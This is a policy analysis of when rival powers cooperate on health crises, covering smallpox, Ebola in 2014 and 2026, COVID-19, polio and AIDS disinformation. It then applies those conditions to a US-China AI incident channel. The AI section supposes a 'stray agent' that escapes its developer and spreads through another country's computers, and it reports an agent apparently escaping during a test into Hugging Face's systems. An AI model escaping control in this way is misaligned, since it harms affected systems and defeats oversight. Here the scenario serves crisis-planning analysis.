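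The DRC told the WHO about a possible outbreak on 5 May, and laboratories confirmed it on 15 May. The WHO's Director-General declared an international health emergency two days later, before the expert committee had met. By then the eastern province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Two travellers from the DRC had also tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, with no apparent link between them. Eight of the first 13 samples from the DRC were positive. The WHO took these findings as a sign that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected.

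By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to the WHO. The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached. According to the Africa CDC, the epidemic had caused 1.5 times as many cases and deaths at 28 weeks as the West African one had at the same stage (Xinhua, *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress*, 2026).

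### American money and the empty seat in Geneva

The United States still helped pay for the Ebola response after it left the WHO. It announced its first $23 million on 19 May and had provided $887 million by 23 September, according to AFP's *US releases additional $267 million to combat Ebola outbreak* (2026).

| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | DRC, 2018–2020 | DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early American money | $21 million from USAID, March–August 2014 | $98 million in the first 11 months | $887 million in just over four months |
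| Emergency request to Congress | $6.2 billion, about eight months after confirmation | None | $1.4 billion, the month after confirmation |
| US CDC opens its emergency centre | After 110 days | After about 10 months | After 2 days |
| American share of donors' money | 41% | 34% | 41% of pledges to the joint plan by June |

All of these figures except the $887 million come from KFF. The early sum for 2014 excludes CDC spending, which had passed $16.7 million by that October. Even with that included, the United States provided more than 20 times as much in the first months of the 2026 epidemic as in those of 2014. The comparison makes the present response look a little better than it is, because the American effort in 2014 was very small until September and prices have risen since.

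Pledged money can also be slow to reach the field. In mid-June, responders had received less than a tenth of what donors had promised, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). Congress had not approved the $1.4 billion by July.

The exit had a clearer effect on contact with the WHO. The United States is not formally coordinating with the organisation, for the first time in a major Ebola response, according to KFF. No formal American delegation took part when health officials held emergency meetings in Geneva in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026). The political scientist Joshua Busby reports in *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* (2026) that the administration suspended information sharing with the WHO when it announced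 the withdrawal.

The DRC, the WHO and the Africa CDC nevertheless included American agencies in their joint response plan. It lists the US CDC as co-leader of the work on surveillance and epidemiology and the work on laboratories and genetic sequencing, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American medical research agency, as a partner in clinical trials. US CDC staff would struggle to do these jobs without dealing with WHO staff, so some working-level contact has probably survived. But a list of partners is weak evidence of how well they work together, and KFF warns that the lack of formal relations could hinder communication.

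Although the administration had rejected the WHO, the United States also kept working with other international bodies, including the UN's humanitarian office, its food and children's agencies and the International Organization for Migration. On 14 May, the day before laboratories confirmed the outbreak, it announced $1.8 billion for the humanitarian office, including $350 million for the DRC, South Sudan and Uganda, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026). It gave another $50 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine research.

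### China's smaller part

China stayed in the WHO, but its known contribution is modest. Five Chinese specialists reached Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, on 2 June for a three-month mission. *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (Nyabiage, 2026) reports that their job was to train and advise local medical institutions, Chinese-owned companies and Chinese residents. The outbreak is in a mining region where Chinese companies have invested heavily, so China had an economic reason to help, as it did in West Africa.

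A second team left Beijing on 2 July. Its leader, Gu Zhiqiang, said it would set up regular channels of communication with the Congolese authorities and with international organisations such as the WHO (Zhang, *Second batch of China medical expert teams to head to DRC*, 2026). A third team arrived on 1 August, according to Xinhua's *China's third medical expert team arrives in DR Congo* (2026).

China also gave the Africa CDC $2 million in late June and $2.5 million in mid-July, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC commends China for support in Ebola response* (2026). The United States had pledged at least $375 million by then, and China had offered about $123 million in 2014. The $4.5 million total excludes the cost of the medical teams, China's WHO dues and anything it gave later, but the difference is still very large. Membership of a shared body evidently does not make a state contribute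 much.

So far the two governments have acted in parallel, with no sign that they adjusted their plans to each other as they did over laboratories in 2014. According to Semafor's *State Department memo says US Ebola response beats China’s* (2026), the State Department argued in an internal memo circulated on 5 June 2026 that the American response was better than China's, noting that the United States had become the largest donor and that China had only recently promised help.

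The American exit from the WHO does not by itself explain this competition over credit, because the two countries also competed for credit in Liberia in 2014, when both were members. A neutral body can take the credit only if governments are willing to give it up.

### Why the epidemic grew so large

The epidemic began shortly after the United States left the WHO, and it has grown faster than any earlier Ebola outbreak. Several other things were also different this time, so the timing does not show that the US exit made the epidemic worse.

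| | West Africa, 2014–2016 | DRC, 2018–2020 | DRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict in the area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine at the start | No | Yes | No |
| USAID leading the American response | Yes | Yes | No, dissolved in 2025 |
| United States in the WHO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cases | 28,610 | 3,470 | 12,550 by 2 December |

The epidemic of 2018 is the closest comparison, because it struck the same two provinces, Ituri and North Kivu, and armed groups were active there then too. It caused 3,470 cases in 22 months, whereas the present one had caused 3,200 by 25 July, only ten weeks after laboratories confirmed it. Responders vaccinated more than 236,000 people during the earlier epidemic. The Bundibugyo virus, which caused the present one, had no approved vaccine or treatment, and trials of candidates began only in July 2026. The lack of a vaccine is probably the most important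 difference, but USAID no longer existed and the United States had left the WHO, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The conflict is still making the work harder. In each of the eight weeks up to early December, health workers followed up only 79% to 84% of patients' contacts, against a target of 95%. They did worst in North Kivu. The WHO attributes this to insecurity, poor transport and phone coverage, a lack of resources, and frightened or displaced communities. *‘We Live With Fear’* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that in June, travel bans and fighting had left health workers short of tests and protective clothing.

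Confirming the virus also took nearly a month from the first known death, Busby writes, partly because samples from a local laboratory reached the central government at the wrong temperature. USAID had previously overseen the transport of such samples. Atul Gawande, a former senior USAID official, contrasted this with a 2022 outbreak that officials detected within 48 hours. He had reason to defend the agency, but the account of the spoiled samples is specific and plausible. Better transport might not have been enough, because the rapid tests used in the field were not designed to detect this virus.

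The cuts to American aid are therefore a more direct explanation for late detection than the exit from the WHO. Busby cites reports that aid to the DRC fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $430 million in 2025. Charities that had trained people in rapid response and safe burial laid off staff. However, KFF's figures for health aid alone show no such fall. The United States spent $165.8 million on health in the DRC in the 2025 financial year, compared with $146.4 million in 2018. Most of that went on malaria, HIV and similar programmes, so the monitoring of new outbreaks could have suffered without a fall in the total.

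Like the aid cuts, the exit reduced funding, because the United States had been the WHO's largest donor. Busby argues that losing US support strained an organisation that never had much spare capacity. This is the most likely way the exit made the epidemic worse, though no study has measured the effect.

Nigeria and Kenya provide some evidence that the American exit was not decisive. Both had cases of the same virus, with no vaccine and with the United States outside the WHO, and both appear to have stopped it. By early December it was still spreading only in the DRC. The exit was the same for all three countries, so it cannot explain why they fared differently. Nigeria and Kenya were also warned before the virus reached them, and neither faced an outbreak that had spread unseen in a war zone.

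### The administration's defence and its critics

The administration defends its response mainly by pointing to the money. In June the State Department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the United States was mobilising significant resources to contain the disease and protect Americans (Adow, 2026, *US responds to ongoing Ebola outbreak*). The department denies that closing USAID has hurt the response. In KFF's comparison, the government acted about as quickly as in 2014 and 2018 and with more money, which supports part of this defence.

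Critics answer that money cannot replace what the administration dismantled. Gambino and Nabunya (2026), in *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, attribute the failure to contain the disease partly to cuts in international aid, but also to the lack of an effective vaccine, poor health care and the conflict.

The most detailed criticism concerns borders. The White House decided that Americans exposed to Ebola would not come home for treatment, and set up a 50-bed quarantine camp for them in Kenya. In July it barred citizens from flights to the United States if they had been anywhere in the DRC in the previous 21 days. Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 50 people for *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo*, and 19 of them said that these rules had sharply reduced the number of American medical volunteers. Franklin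 Graham, who runs the charity Samaritan's Purse, said that the share of Americans among staff at its treatment centres in the DRC had fallen from 80% to about 20%.

A health department spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, replied that keeping the disease out and fighting it at its source were "both essential parts of our response". Graham's figures suggest that the rules have made it harder to fight Ebola where it is spreading, though stopping it at the border is a legitimate aim. The WHO had advised every country against travel restrictions, but its advice is not binding even on members, so staying in the organisation would not have prevented the policy.

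The 2026 epidemic shows that a major power can leave the WHO and still be the largest donor to an emergency response, and that its scientists can still help run parts of it. But it is not evidence of how rivals would manage without a neutral body, because the WHO declared the emergency, helped write the joint plan and publishes the case counts that everyone relies on, including the United States.

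The Africa CDC has also done some of what the WHO did for the superpowers during the smallpox campaign. China gives it money, and American scientists are helping to lead work under a plan that the Africa CDC helped to write. This falls well short of coordination between the two governments, but it suggests that rivals who want to support the same effort need an intermediary that both accept, though not always the WHO.

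## Which conditions the cases support

The smallpox study CSIS produced with the Brookings Institution attributes the superpowers' cooperation to three factors: the WHO brought them together, eradication served each side's interests, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. These factors fit the smallpox campaign well, but they leave out much of what had changed by the time of COVID-19.

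The cases suggest five more conditions to consider. A government's interest in fighting a disease is separate from its exposure to it, because a government can gain prestige by ending a disease that hardly threatens its own people. Smallpox eradication combined Soviet vaccine with American money, which raises the question of whether each side must need something from the other. The Soviet weapons programme is a reason to consider military value, and COVID-19 is a reason to consider blame and whether anyone knew how to stop the disease.

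The eight candidate conditions are:

- Shared exposure: the problem, if it continues, will cause serious harm or expense at home for both rivals.
- Gain on each side's own terms: each government expects cooperation to serve its own goals better than acting alone or staying out.
- Complementary contributions: each rival can spare something that the effort needs and that the other cannot easily supply.
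- Room for officials: working-level officials may settle practical matters with their counterparts without asking their leaders each time.
- A neutral body: an organisation that both rivals accept can bring them together and coordinate the work.
- Little military value: nothing that the rivals share would give either of them a significant military advantage.
- No dispute over blame: neither government publicly accuses the other of causing or hiding the problem.
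- A known remedy: a method that can prevent or stop the harm exists before the joint work begins.

The smallpox marks concern the United States and the Soviet Union from 1967. The other marks concern the United States and China, and the ones for COVID-19 describe the first months of 2020.

| Condition | Smallpox | Ebola in 2014 | COVID-19 | Ebola in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
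| Gain on each side's own terms | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Complementary contributions | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| Room for officials | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| A neutral body | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Little military value | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| No dispute over blame | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| A known remedy | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
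| Cooperation between the rivals | Sustained | Limited | Little | None known |

Several marks are matters of judgement. Smallpox vaccine had little military value, but the specimens that went to Moscow and Atlanta could contain live virus. In 2014 there were methods of containing Ebola but no vaccine for general use. The United States and Russia disputed blame in 2014, though the United States and China did not. Russian propaganda outlets claimed that the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa had engineered Ebola as a weapon, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*.

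Shared exposure was greatest during COVID-19, when the rivals cooperated little. In 2026 neither government is known to blame the other for the Ebola epidemic, yet they have worked separately. Neither shared exposure nor the absence of blame is therefore enough on its own to produce cooperation.

### What a few cases can show

A condition is necessary if rivals never cooperate without it, so one clear case of cooperation without it is enough to show that it isn't necessary. A condition is helpful if it makes cooperation more likely or easier when other things are equal. A single exception can't refute the claim that a condition is helpful, but supporting that claim takes many comparisons between cases that differ in little else.

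The CSIS-Brookings project set out to study past cooperation between rivals. Such cases can show how cooperation worked, but they are poor evidence of what caused it, because anything the successes share will look like a cause even if the failures had it too. The WHO, for example, existed throughout the smallpox campaign, but it also existed when the superpowers backed different campaigns and during COVID-19.

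The failed attempts at eradication help test which conditions matter. CSIS lists hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria among the diseases involved. The malaria campaign had the WHO's backing, American money and experts who believed in it, but Manela notes that the Soviets had no role. It may have failed for lack of a contribution that only the Soviets could make, like the smallpox vaccine they later supplied.

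Even with failures included, four cases cannot separate eight conditions. Conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and four cases cover at most four of these. Suppose that the amount of cooperation in each case were a weighted sum of the conditions:

cooperation = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈

Each *x* is 1 if a condition is met, ½ if partly met and 0 if not, and each *w* is the importance of that condition. Four cases give four equations with eight unknown weights, so there is either no solution or infinitely many.

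In the table, for example, room for officials and a known remedy have the same marks in all four cases, so moving weight from one to the other would not change any prediction. The same is true of a neutral body and gain on each side's own terms.

Another difficulty is that some of the conditions come from the cases themselves. COVID-19 is the reason for including blame, so the failure to cooperate on COVID-19 is not an independent test of whether blame matters. Examples from outside the four cases provide a fairer test, but adding three still leaves fewer cases than conditions.

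### Typhus and Soviet Russia

In March 1922 delegates from 28 governments met in Warsaw to discuss the epidemics in eastern Europe. Soviet Russia and Soviet Ukraine sent delegates, although Poland had been at war with Soviet Russia in 1920 and neither Soviet state belonged to the League of Nations. According to the League's *European Health Conference* (1922), Russia had about 90,000 cases of typhus annually before the First World War and officially recorded three million in 1920. Cases fell sharply in 1921, but by the end of the year famine was driving infected people westwards.

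The delegates concluded that guarding Russia's western frontier would not work unless health services also fought the epidemics inside Russia and Ukraine. Experts thought £1.5 million would pay for valuable work. Every delegation accepted the technical plan.

The majority at the conference chose the League's health organisation to run it. Russia and Ukraine voted against this and proposed a special committee in which all countries would have equal rights. They also abstained on a proposal to divide the costs according to the League's scale. The conference attached their text to its report as a minority resolution.

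Soviet Russia thus agreed with a recent enemy on what to do, but rejected the organisation that most delegates wanted in charge. This suggests that rivals can reach technical agreement without a body they both regard as neutral. It is weaker evidence that rivals can act together, because the delegates had no authority to commit their governments' money.

The League's Epidemic Commission, which governments paid for, worked in Soviet Russia, Ukraine and three other countries before it closed in December 1923. *Assistance and not mere relief*, Marta Balinska's chapter in a 1995 book edited by Paul Weindling, describes its work. The commission acted only through each country's own health service, which probably made it easier for Soviet Russia to accept help from an organisation it did not want in control.

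### The polio vaccine trials

Albert Sabin needed to test his oral polio vaccine on a large population, and the United States was a poor place to do it. Millions of American children had already received Jonas Salk's earlier vaccine, so researchers could not have measured the added effect of Sabin's. Public trust was also low because a faulty batch of the Salk vaccine had given almost 200 people paralytic polio in 1955. The Soviet Union had a growing polio problem and could organise mass vaccination.

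Vargha's *Sabin Saves the Day* traces the exchange to 1956, when Mikhail Chumakov and two colleagues visited American laboratories and Sabin spent a month in the Soviet Union. One of those colleagues, Anatoli Smorodintsev, began trials in 1957 with 67 children. Sabin later sent Chumakov enough vaccine for 300,000 people. By the end of 1959, Soviet teams had vaccinated more than 15 million people. The Soviet side took most of the risk because its own citizens received the vaccine.

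The US Department of Defense warned that the materials and research could help make biological weapons, but the FBI and the State Department approved the exchange. No international body managed the exchange, although a committee of WHO experts supported larger trials of such vaccines in 1958. That year the two governments also signed the Lacy-Zarubin Agreement on scientific and cultural exchanges, which, Newsday reports, gave their health cooperation an official structure.

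The polio trials are strong evidence that rivals can cooperate without a neutral manager, with materials that might have military uses, and before anyone has proved a remedy on a large scale. They also support the idea that it helps when each side contributes something the other lacks, since Sabin had a promising vaccine and his Soviet colleagues could test it.

The trials are weaker evidence that scientists can act on their own. Sabin needed his government's permission to travel, and not every American scientist got it. According to Vargha, the US government rejected about 600 passport applications on political grounds in the 1950s, up to 1958.

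### AIDS and false accusations

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter claiming that AIDS had come from American biological weapons research. In September 1985 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent its Bulgarian counterpart a telegram, now published by the Wilson Center, saying that it was working to spread this belief abroad. A Soviet weekly repeated the story that October. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) reports that the story appeared in more than 80 countries in 1987.

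Viktor Zhdanov, who had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, was the leading Soviet expert on AIDS by 1986, when a reporter asked him whether the United States had developed the virus. "That is a ridiculous question," he replied. "Perhaps it was the Martians." The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) quotes this reply and cites several other occasions on which he explained that the virus was natural. State media continued to print the accusation. Soviet health experts were free enough to contradict the campaign but could not stop it.

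The Soviet accusation about AIDS made scientific cooperation harder, but it is difficult to tell by how much. *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (Bailey, 1987) quotes an American expert who found it "a bit difficult" to promote exchanges with a government making such a charge. Bailey, a State Department official working against the disinformation campaign, did not name the expert.

Contact continued despite the charges. Soviet experts took part in a WHO meeting on AIDS in May 1987. A US State Department cable from that year reports that the Politburo had approved more AIDS research with Western specialists, even while the charges kept appearing. That summer an American official threatened to suspend cooperation on AIDS research unless the charges stopped, according to the educational website Hi-story Lessons.

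On 30 October 1987 the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story. Schoen and Lamb link this promise to a quarrel three days earlier, in which the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained to Secretary of State George Shultz about *Soviet Influence Activities*. Their study aims to explain why the small group that wrote that report succeeded, so it may give the group too much credit. The threat to research cooperation and Gorbachev's wish for better relations are also plausible causes. McSweegan reports in *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* that the American and Soviet academies of science and medicine were due to discuss joint research on AIDS, about two years after the campaign had been fully active.

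The AIDS dispute suggests that blame can damage cooperation without ending it, and that leaders can withdraw an accusation when they want something in return. These lessons may apply poorly to COVID-19, however, because the Soviet government could drop a story that its own security service had spread, while no government can settle where COVID-19 came from by promising to stop talking about it.

### Does health stand apart from politics?

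The American bacteriologist Hans Zinsser wrote in 1935 that international cooperation against epidemics "placidly continues", however hostile states otherwise become. Manela finds that this outlook was well established by the 1930s. If Zinsser was right, rivals should be able to cooperate on almost any disease, and the eight conditions would matter much less.

The Warsaw conference partly supports this view, because recent enemies agreed on a technical plan. But their agreement ended when they had to decide who would control the plan. The COVID-19 pandemic is a clear counterexample.

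Vargha argues that politics shaped even the polio work, which looks like a triumph of science over the Cold War. A thaw in relations made the exchange possible, and rivalry had increased research funding. Political suspicion affected how scientists judged the new vaccine, and whether a country belonged to the Eastern or Western bloc influenced its decision to adopt the vaccine. The openings between the blocs later closed.

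Even credit for vaccine research was politically sensitive. In 1961 Alexander Langmuir, the American epidemiologist whose methods later helped the smallpox campaign, assured Congress that research on the new polio vaccines had begun in the United States before anyone tested them abroad.

Other historians treat politics as a cause of health cooperation. The history magazine Distillations argues that each superpower's domestic concerns drove its work against disease during the Cold War. Manela calls the smallpox campaign a paradox, because competition for influence in poor countries helped produce the superpowers' most successful collaboration.

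These objections are convincing. Leaders have to permit cooperation before specialists can manage it, and they can withdraw that permission. Leaders in Washington and Moscow left the smallpox staff alone partly because the programme was cheap and suited both governments. Health officials' freedom may therefore be partly a result of political gain rather than a separate cause of cooperation.

### The stronger and weaker conditions

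The cases most strongly support the condition that each rival has something the other lacks. Rivals clearly cooperated when one had smallpox vaccine and the other had cash, when one had a polio vaccine and the other could test it, and when China had laboratories that the United States wanted in West Africa. The condition was missing in the malaria campaign, which had no role for the Soviet Union, and in early 2020, when the United States and China were short of the same supplies. But the condition is not enough by itself. In 2014 Chinese medics could have staffed American-built wards, and the two governments did not arrange it.

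For rival states to cooperate, each probably has to expect a gain on its own terms. This is partly true by definition, since governments seldom cooperate when they expect to lose. Testing this condition requires evidence of what leaders wanted before they acted. The smallpox records provide some, and they show that the prospect of saving money was not enough to persuade American leaders.

A dispute over blame is a serious obstacle to cooperation, especially when each government has to explain deaths at home. The AIDS case shows that cooperation is still possible despite such a dispute. In 2026, the absence of a dispute over blame has not been enough to bring the rivals together.

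Giving officials room to settle problems themselves helps once leaders have agreed to cooperate. It matters most in long programmes, where faulty vaccine or a quarrel over jobs might otherwise reach politicians. A neutral body also helps but is not necessary, since the polio exchange had no neutral manager and the Warsaw delegates agreed on a plan without agreeing on who should run it.

The cases give only weak support to the general requirement that shared materials have little military value. American officials approved the polio exchange despite the Pentagon's warning, and the smallpox campaign shared specimens of a virus with obvious military uses. In both cases, though, the Americans suspected a danger but had no proof of one.

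A known remedy makes a large programme easier to plan, though rivals can also cooperate to develop or test one. But a remedy does not bring rivals together by itself. Manela quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's joke, "Having vaccine, we identified smallpox," and replies that the vaccine had existed long before anyone tried to eradicate the disease. Zhdanov made his proposal 162 years after Jenner's discovery.

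Shared exposure has the weakest support as a predictor of cooperation, although calls for joint action rely on it most often. It gives governments a reason to want a problem solved, but COVID-19 showed that it can also turn them against each other once the harm has reached both countries.

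## Which of the conditions an AI crisis would meet

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Its rules are still mostly unknown, and how much it would help depends on the kind of crisis. The two governments would have a common enemy if criminals used AI to attack both countries, but each would have a reason to stop talking if an AI failure looked like sabotage.

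### The incident channel and the dialogue

American and Chinese leaders first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, and officials met separately to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes these contacts as much more limited than the ties between the two countries' researchers and companies.

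Talks resumed under President Trump. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would set up talks on AI, according to Quartz (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* that teams from both sides discussed AI in September during trade consultations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but this overlooks the earlier Geneva meeting.

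Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House published the results late on 25 September in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

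Xi said during the visit that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, complained that China had published no clear agenda for the talks, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

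Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later he still expected talks that month, but it is unclear whether officials then held the dialogue.

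The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a further agreement about military AI and described it in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, but also that AI must not act alone in "major military actions", which would not cover smaller ones. By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

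The incident channel is just as vague. The answers below come from Berkowitz and two November reports by EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public answer by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What does the channel cover? | Serious incidents involving each country's advanced models |
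| Who sends a warning? | Either government, about its own country's models |
| How serious must an incident be? | Not stated |
| What must a warning contain? | Not stated |
| Who staffs the channel? | Not stated |
| What happens after a warning? | Not stated |

The International Health Regulations give governments a standard checklist and a 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO. The AI channel has no published list or deadline, and no third party would receive the warning. Both depend on governments to report bad news about themselves.

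### Three hypothetical cases

None of these three crises has happened.

- **Criminal attack.** A criminal group uses AI to break into hospitals and power companies in both countries, or to help it make and release a dangerous pathogen in both.
- **Stray agent.** An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks by itself, escapes from a company in one country and spreads through computer systems in the other. At first nobody knows where it came from.
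- **Suspected sabotage.** An AI system from one country fails and causes serious damage in the other. The injured government believes that the failure was deliberate.

The stray agent has a partial precedent. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS cites the incident as a reason for Washington and Beijing to keep talking. But both companies are American, so neither government had to decide whether to believe a rival's explanation.

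| Condition | Criminal attack | Stray agent | Suspected sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Gain on each side's own terms | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Complementary contributions | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Room for officials | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| A neutral body | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Little military value | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
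| No dispute over blame | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| A known remedy | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |

These marks are judgements about imagined events, and different details could change any of them. Adding them up would be misleading, because the historical cases support some conditions much better than others.

### Exposure and gain

The criminal attack clearly meets the condition of shared exposure because it harms both countries. The stray agent at first harms only the country it enters, though it could later spread back. Sabotage initially damages one country, but both face the danger of retaliation. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) gave AI-assisted terrorism and human extinction as examples of harms that would threaten both. COVID-19 also threatened both countries, yet their governments failed to work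 together.

Each government would also gain by helping to catch the criminals, and neither would have to give up an advantage over the other to arrest a gang that attacks them both. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States and China have already agreed to cooperate against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

A government whose company lost control of an agent has a harder choice. It can warn its rival and take the blame at once, or stay silent and hope that nobody traces the agent. Suppose that admitting the escape costs it *A*, that being caught after hiding it costs a larger amount *C*, and that the chance of being caught is *q*. If it considers only its own costs, it should send a warning when

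*q* > *A* / *C*

If being caught hiding an AI system's escape would do a government three times as much harm as admitting it, the government is better off giving a warning once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. This calculation leaves out any damage at home that an early warning would prevent. It suggests that better methods of tracing AI systems would make governments more willing to report their own failures. The Soviet government hid the Aralsk smallpox outbreak, and outsiders did not examine it until decades later.

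In the sabotage case, both governments would gain by avoiding a war that neither wants, but their leaders may not put that first. The injured government might gain support at home by standing firm, and the accused government might prefer a dispute to an inspection of its companies.

### What private companies hold

Public institutions held most of what the smallpox campaign needed. In AI, private companies hold the most capable models, the records of how people use them and much of the expertise. A government that wants to tell its rival what went wrong must first find out from a company, which may fear lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets.

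Governments can still put pressure on companies. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic, an American company, to disable two of its Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A company can disable a model when customers reach it through computers the company controls.

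It cannot do the same with an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy. The best open-weight models are Chinese. If criminals or a stray AI agent were using one, Beijing could order its developer to help but could not shut down every copy. Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to their most capable models, while Washington has considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

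Despite these obstacles, each side would have something to offer. In the criminal attack, each government could arrest suspects on its own territory and demand records from its own companies. In the case of a stray agent, the company that built it would know how it works, while the other country would have the affected machines. Investigators would need both, but the two governments could pool what they had only after working out whose agent it was. In the sabotage case, the accused country could supply company records that might clear it, though its rival might suspect they were false.

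Companies could sometimes deal with each other directly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that firms in rival countries cooperate for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping their products compatible. Engineers who recognise the same fault might share a fix before diplomats have arranged a call. In September OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, according to ABC News.

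Chinese companies may have less safety information ready to share. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the AI safety group Concordia cited in a Jewish World Review column. The figure measures openness more than safety, since a company can test a model without releasing the results.

### Hours instead of weeks

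A slow response costs more when the harm grows quickly. If a problem doubles in size at a steady rate, then during a delay it grows by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In September 2014 Ebola cases were doubling every three weeks, so a six-week delay let them quadruple. If a stray AI agent doubled the number of computers it controlled every six hours, that number would grow 256-fold in 48 hours. The six-hour figure is invented, and a real agent would run out of vulnerable machines or meet defences. But software can copy itself far faster than a virus can pass between people.

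The Defense Telephone Link, the military hotline between the United States and China, requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Existing hotlines also lack staff who could judge how serious an AI incident is. Beijing did not answer American calls after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. China also left the military link unused during crises in 2022 and 2023.

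China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A veteran American diplomat recalls the suspension in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* but still considers talking the right first step. Contacts between officials are most likely to stop in a political crisis, and a serious AI incident could cause one.

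Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, finding that talks between the two governments last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings too in 2022, but they resumed in 2024. The precedent suggests that a narrow dialogue can resume after a crisis, but an AI emergency would require more than that.

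Henderson's smallpox staff had years to build working relations with Moscow. Officials in an AI crisis might not have that time, so they would need authority in advance to confirm an incident, exchange technical details and recommend immediate steps. Bessent's leading role shows that the subject has senior support in the American government, but a warning that has to wait for a cabinet member could arrive too late. Working-level contact is most plausible in the criminal case, where police and technical staff would have a common task. In the sabotage case, leaders would almost certainly take over.

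Some American and Chinese scientists already know each other. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to data from Bucknall and colleagues. These contacts could help officials find someone credible to ask. But most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors, and academics cannot order a company to shut down a model.

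### Who could stand between the two governments

AI has no equivalent of the WHO. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on an international scientific report on AI safety that appeared in interim form in 2024. Such a report can help governments agree on the evidence, but it does not provide emergency staff. Bucknall and colleagues write that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they would miss an event that a company or government kept quiet.

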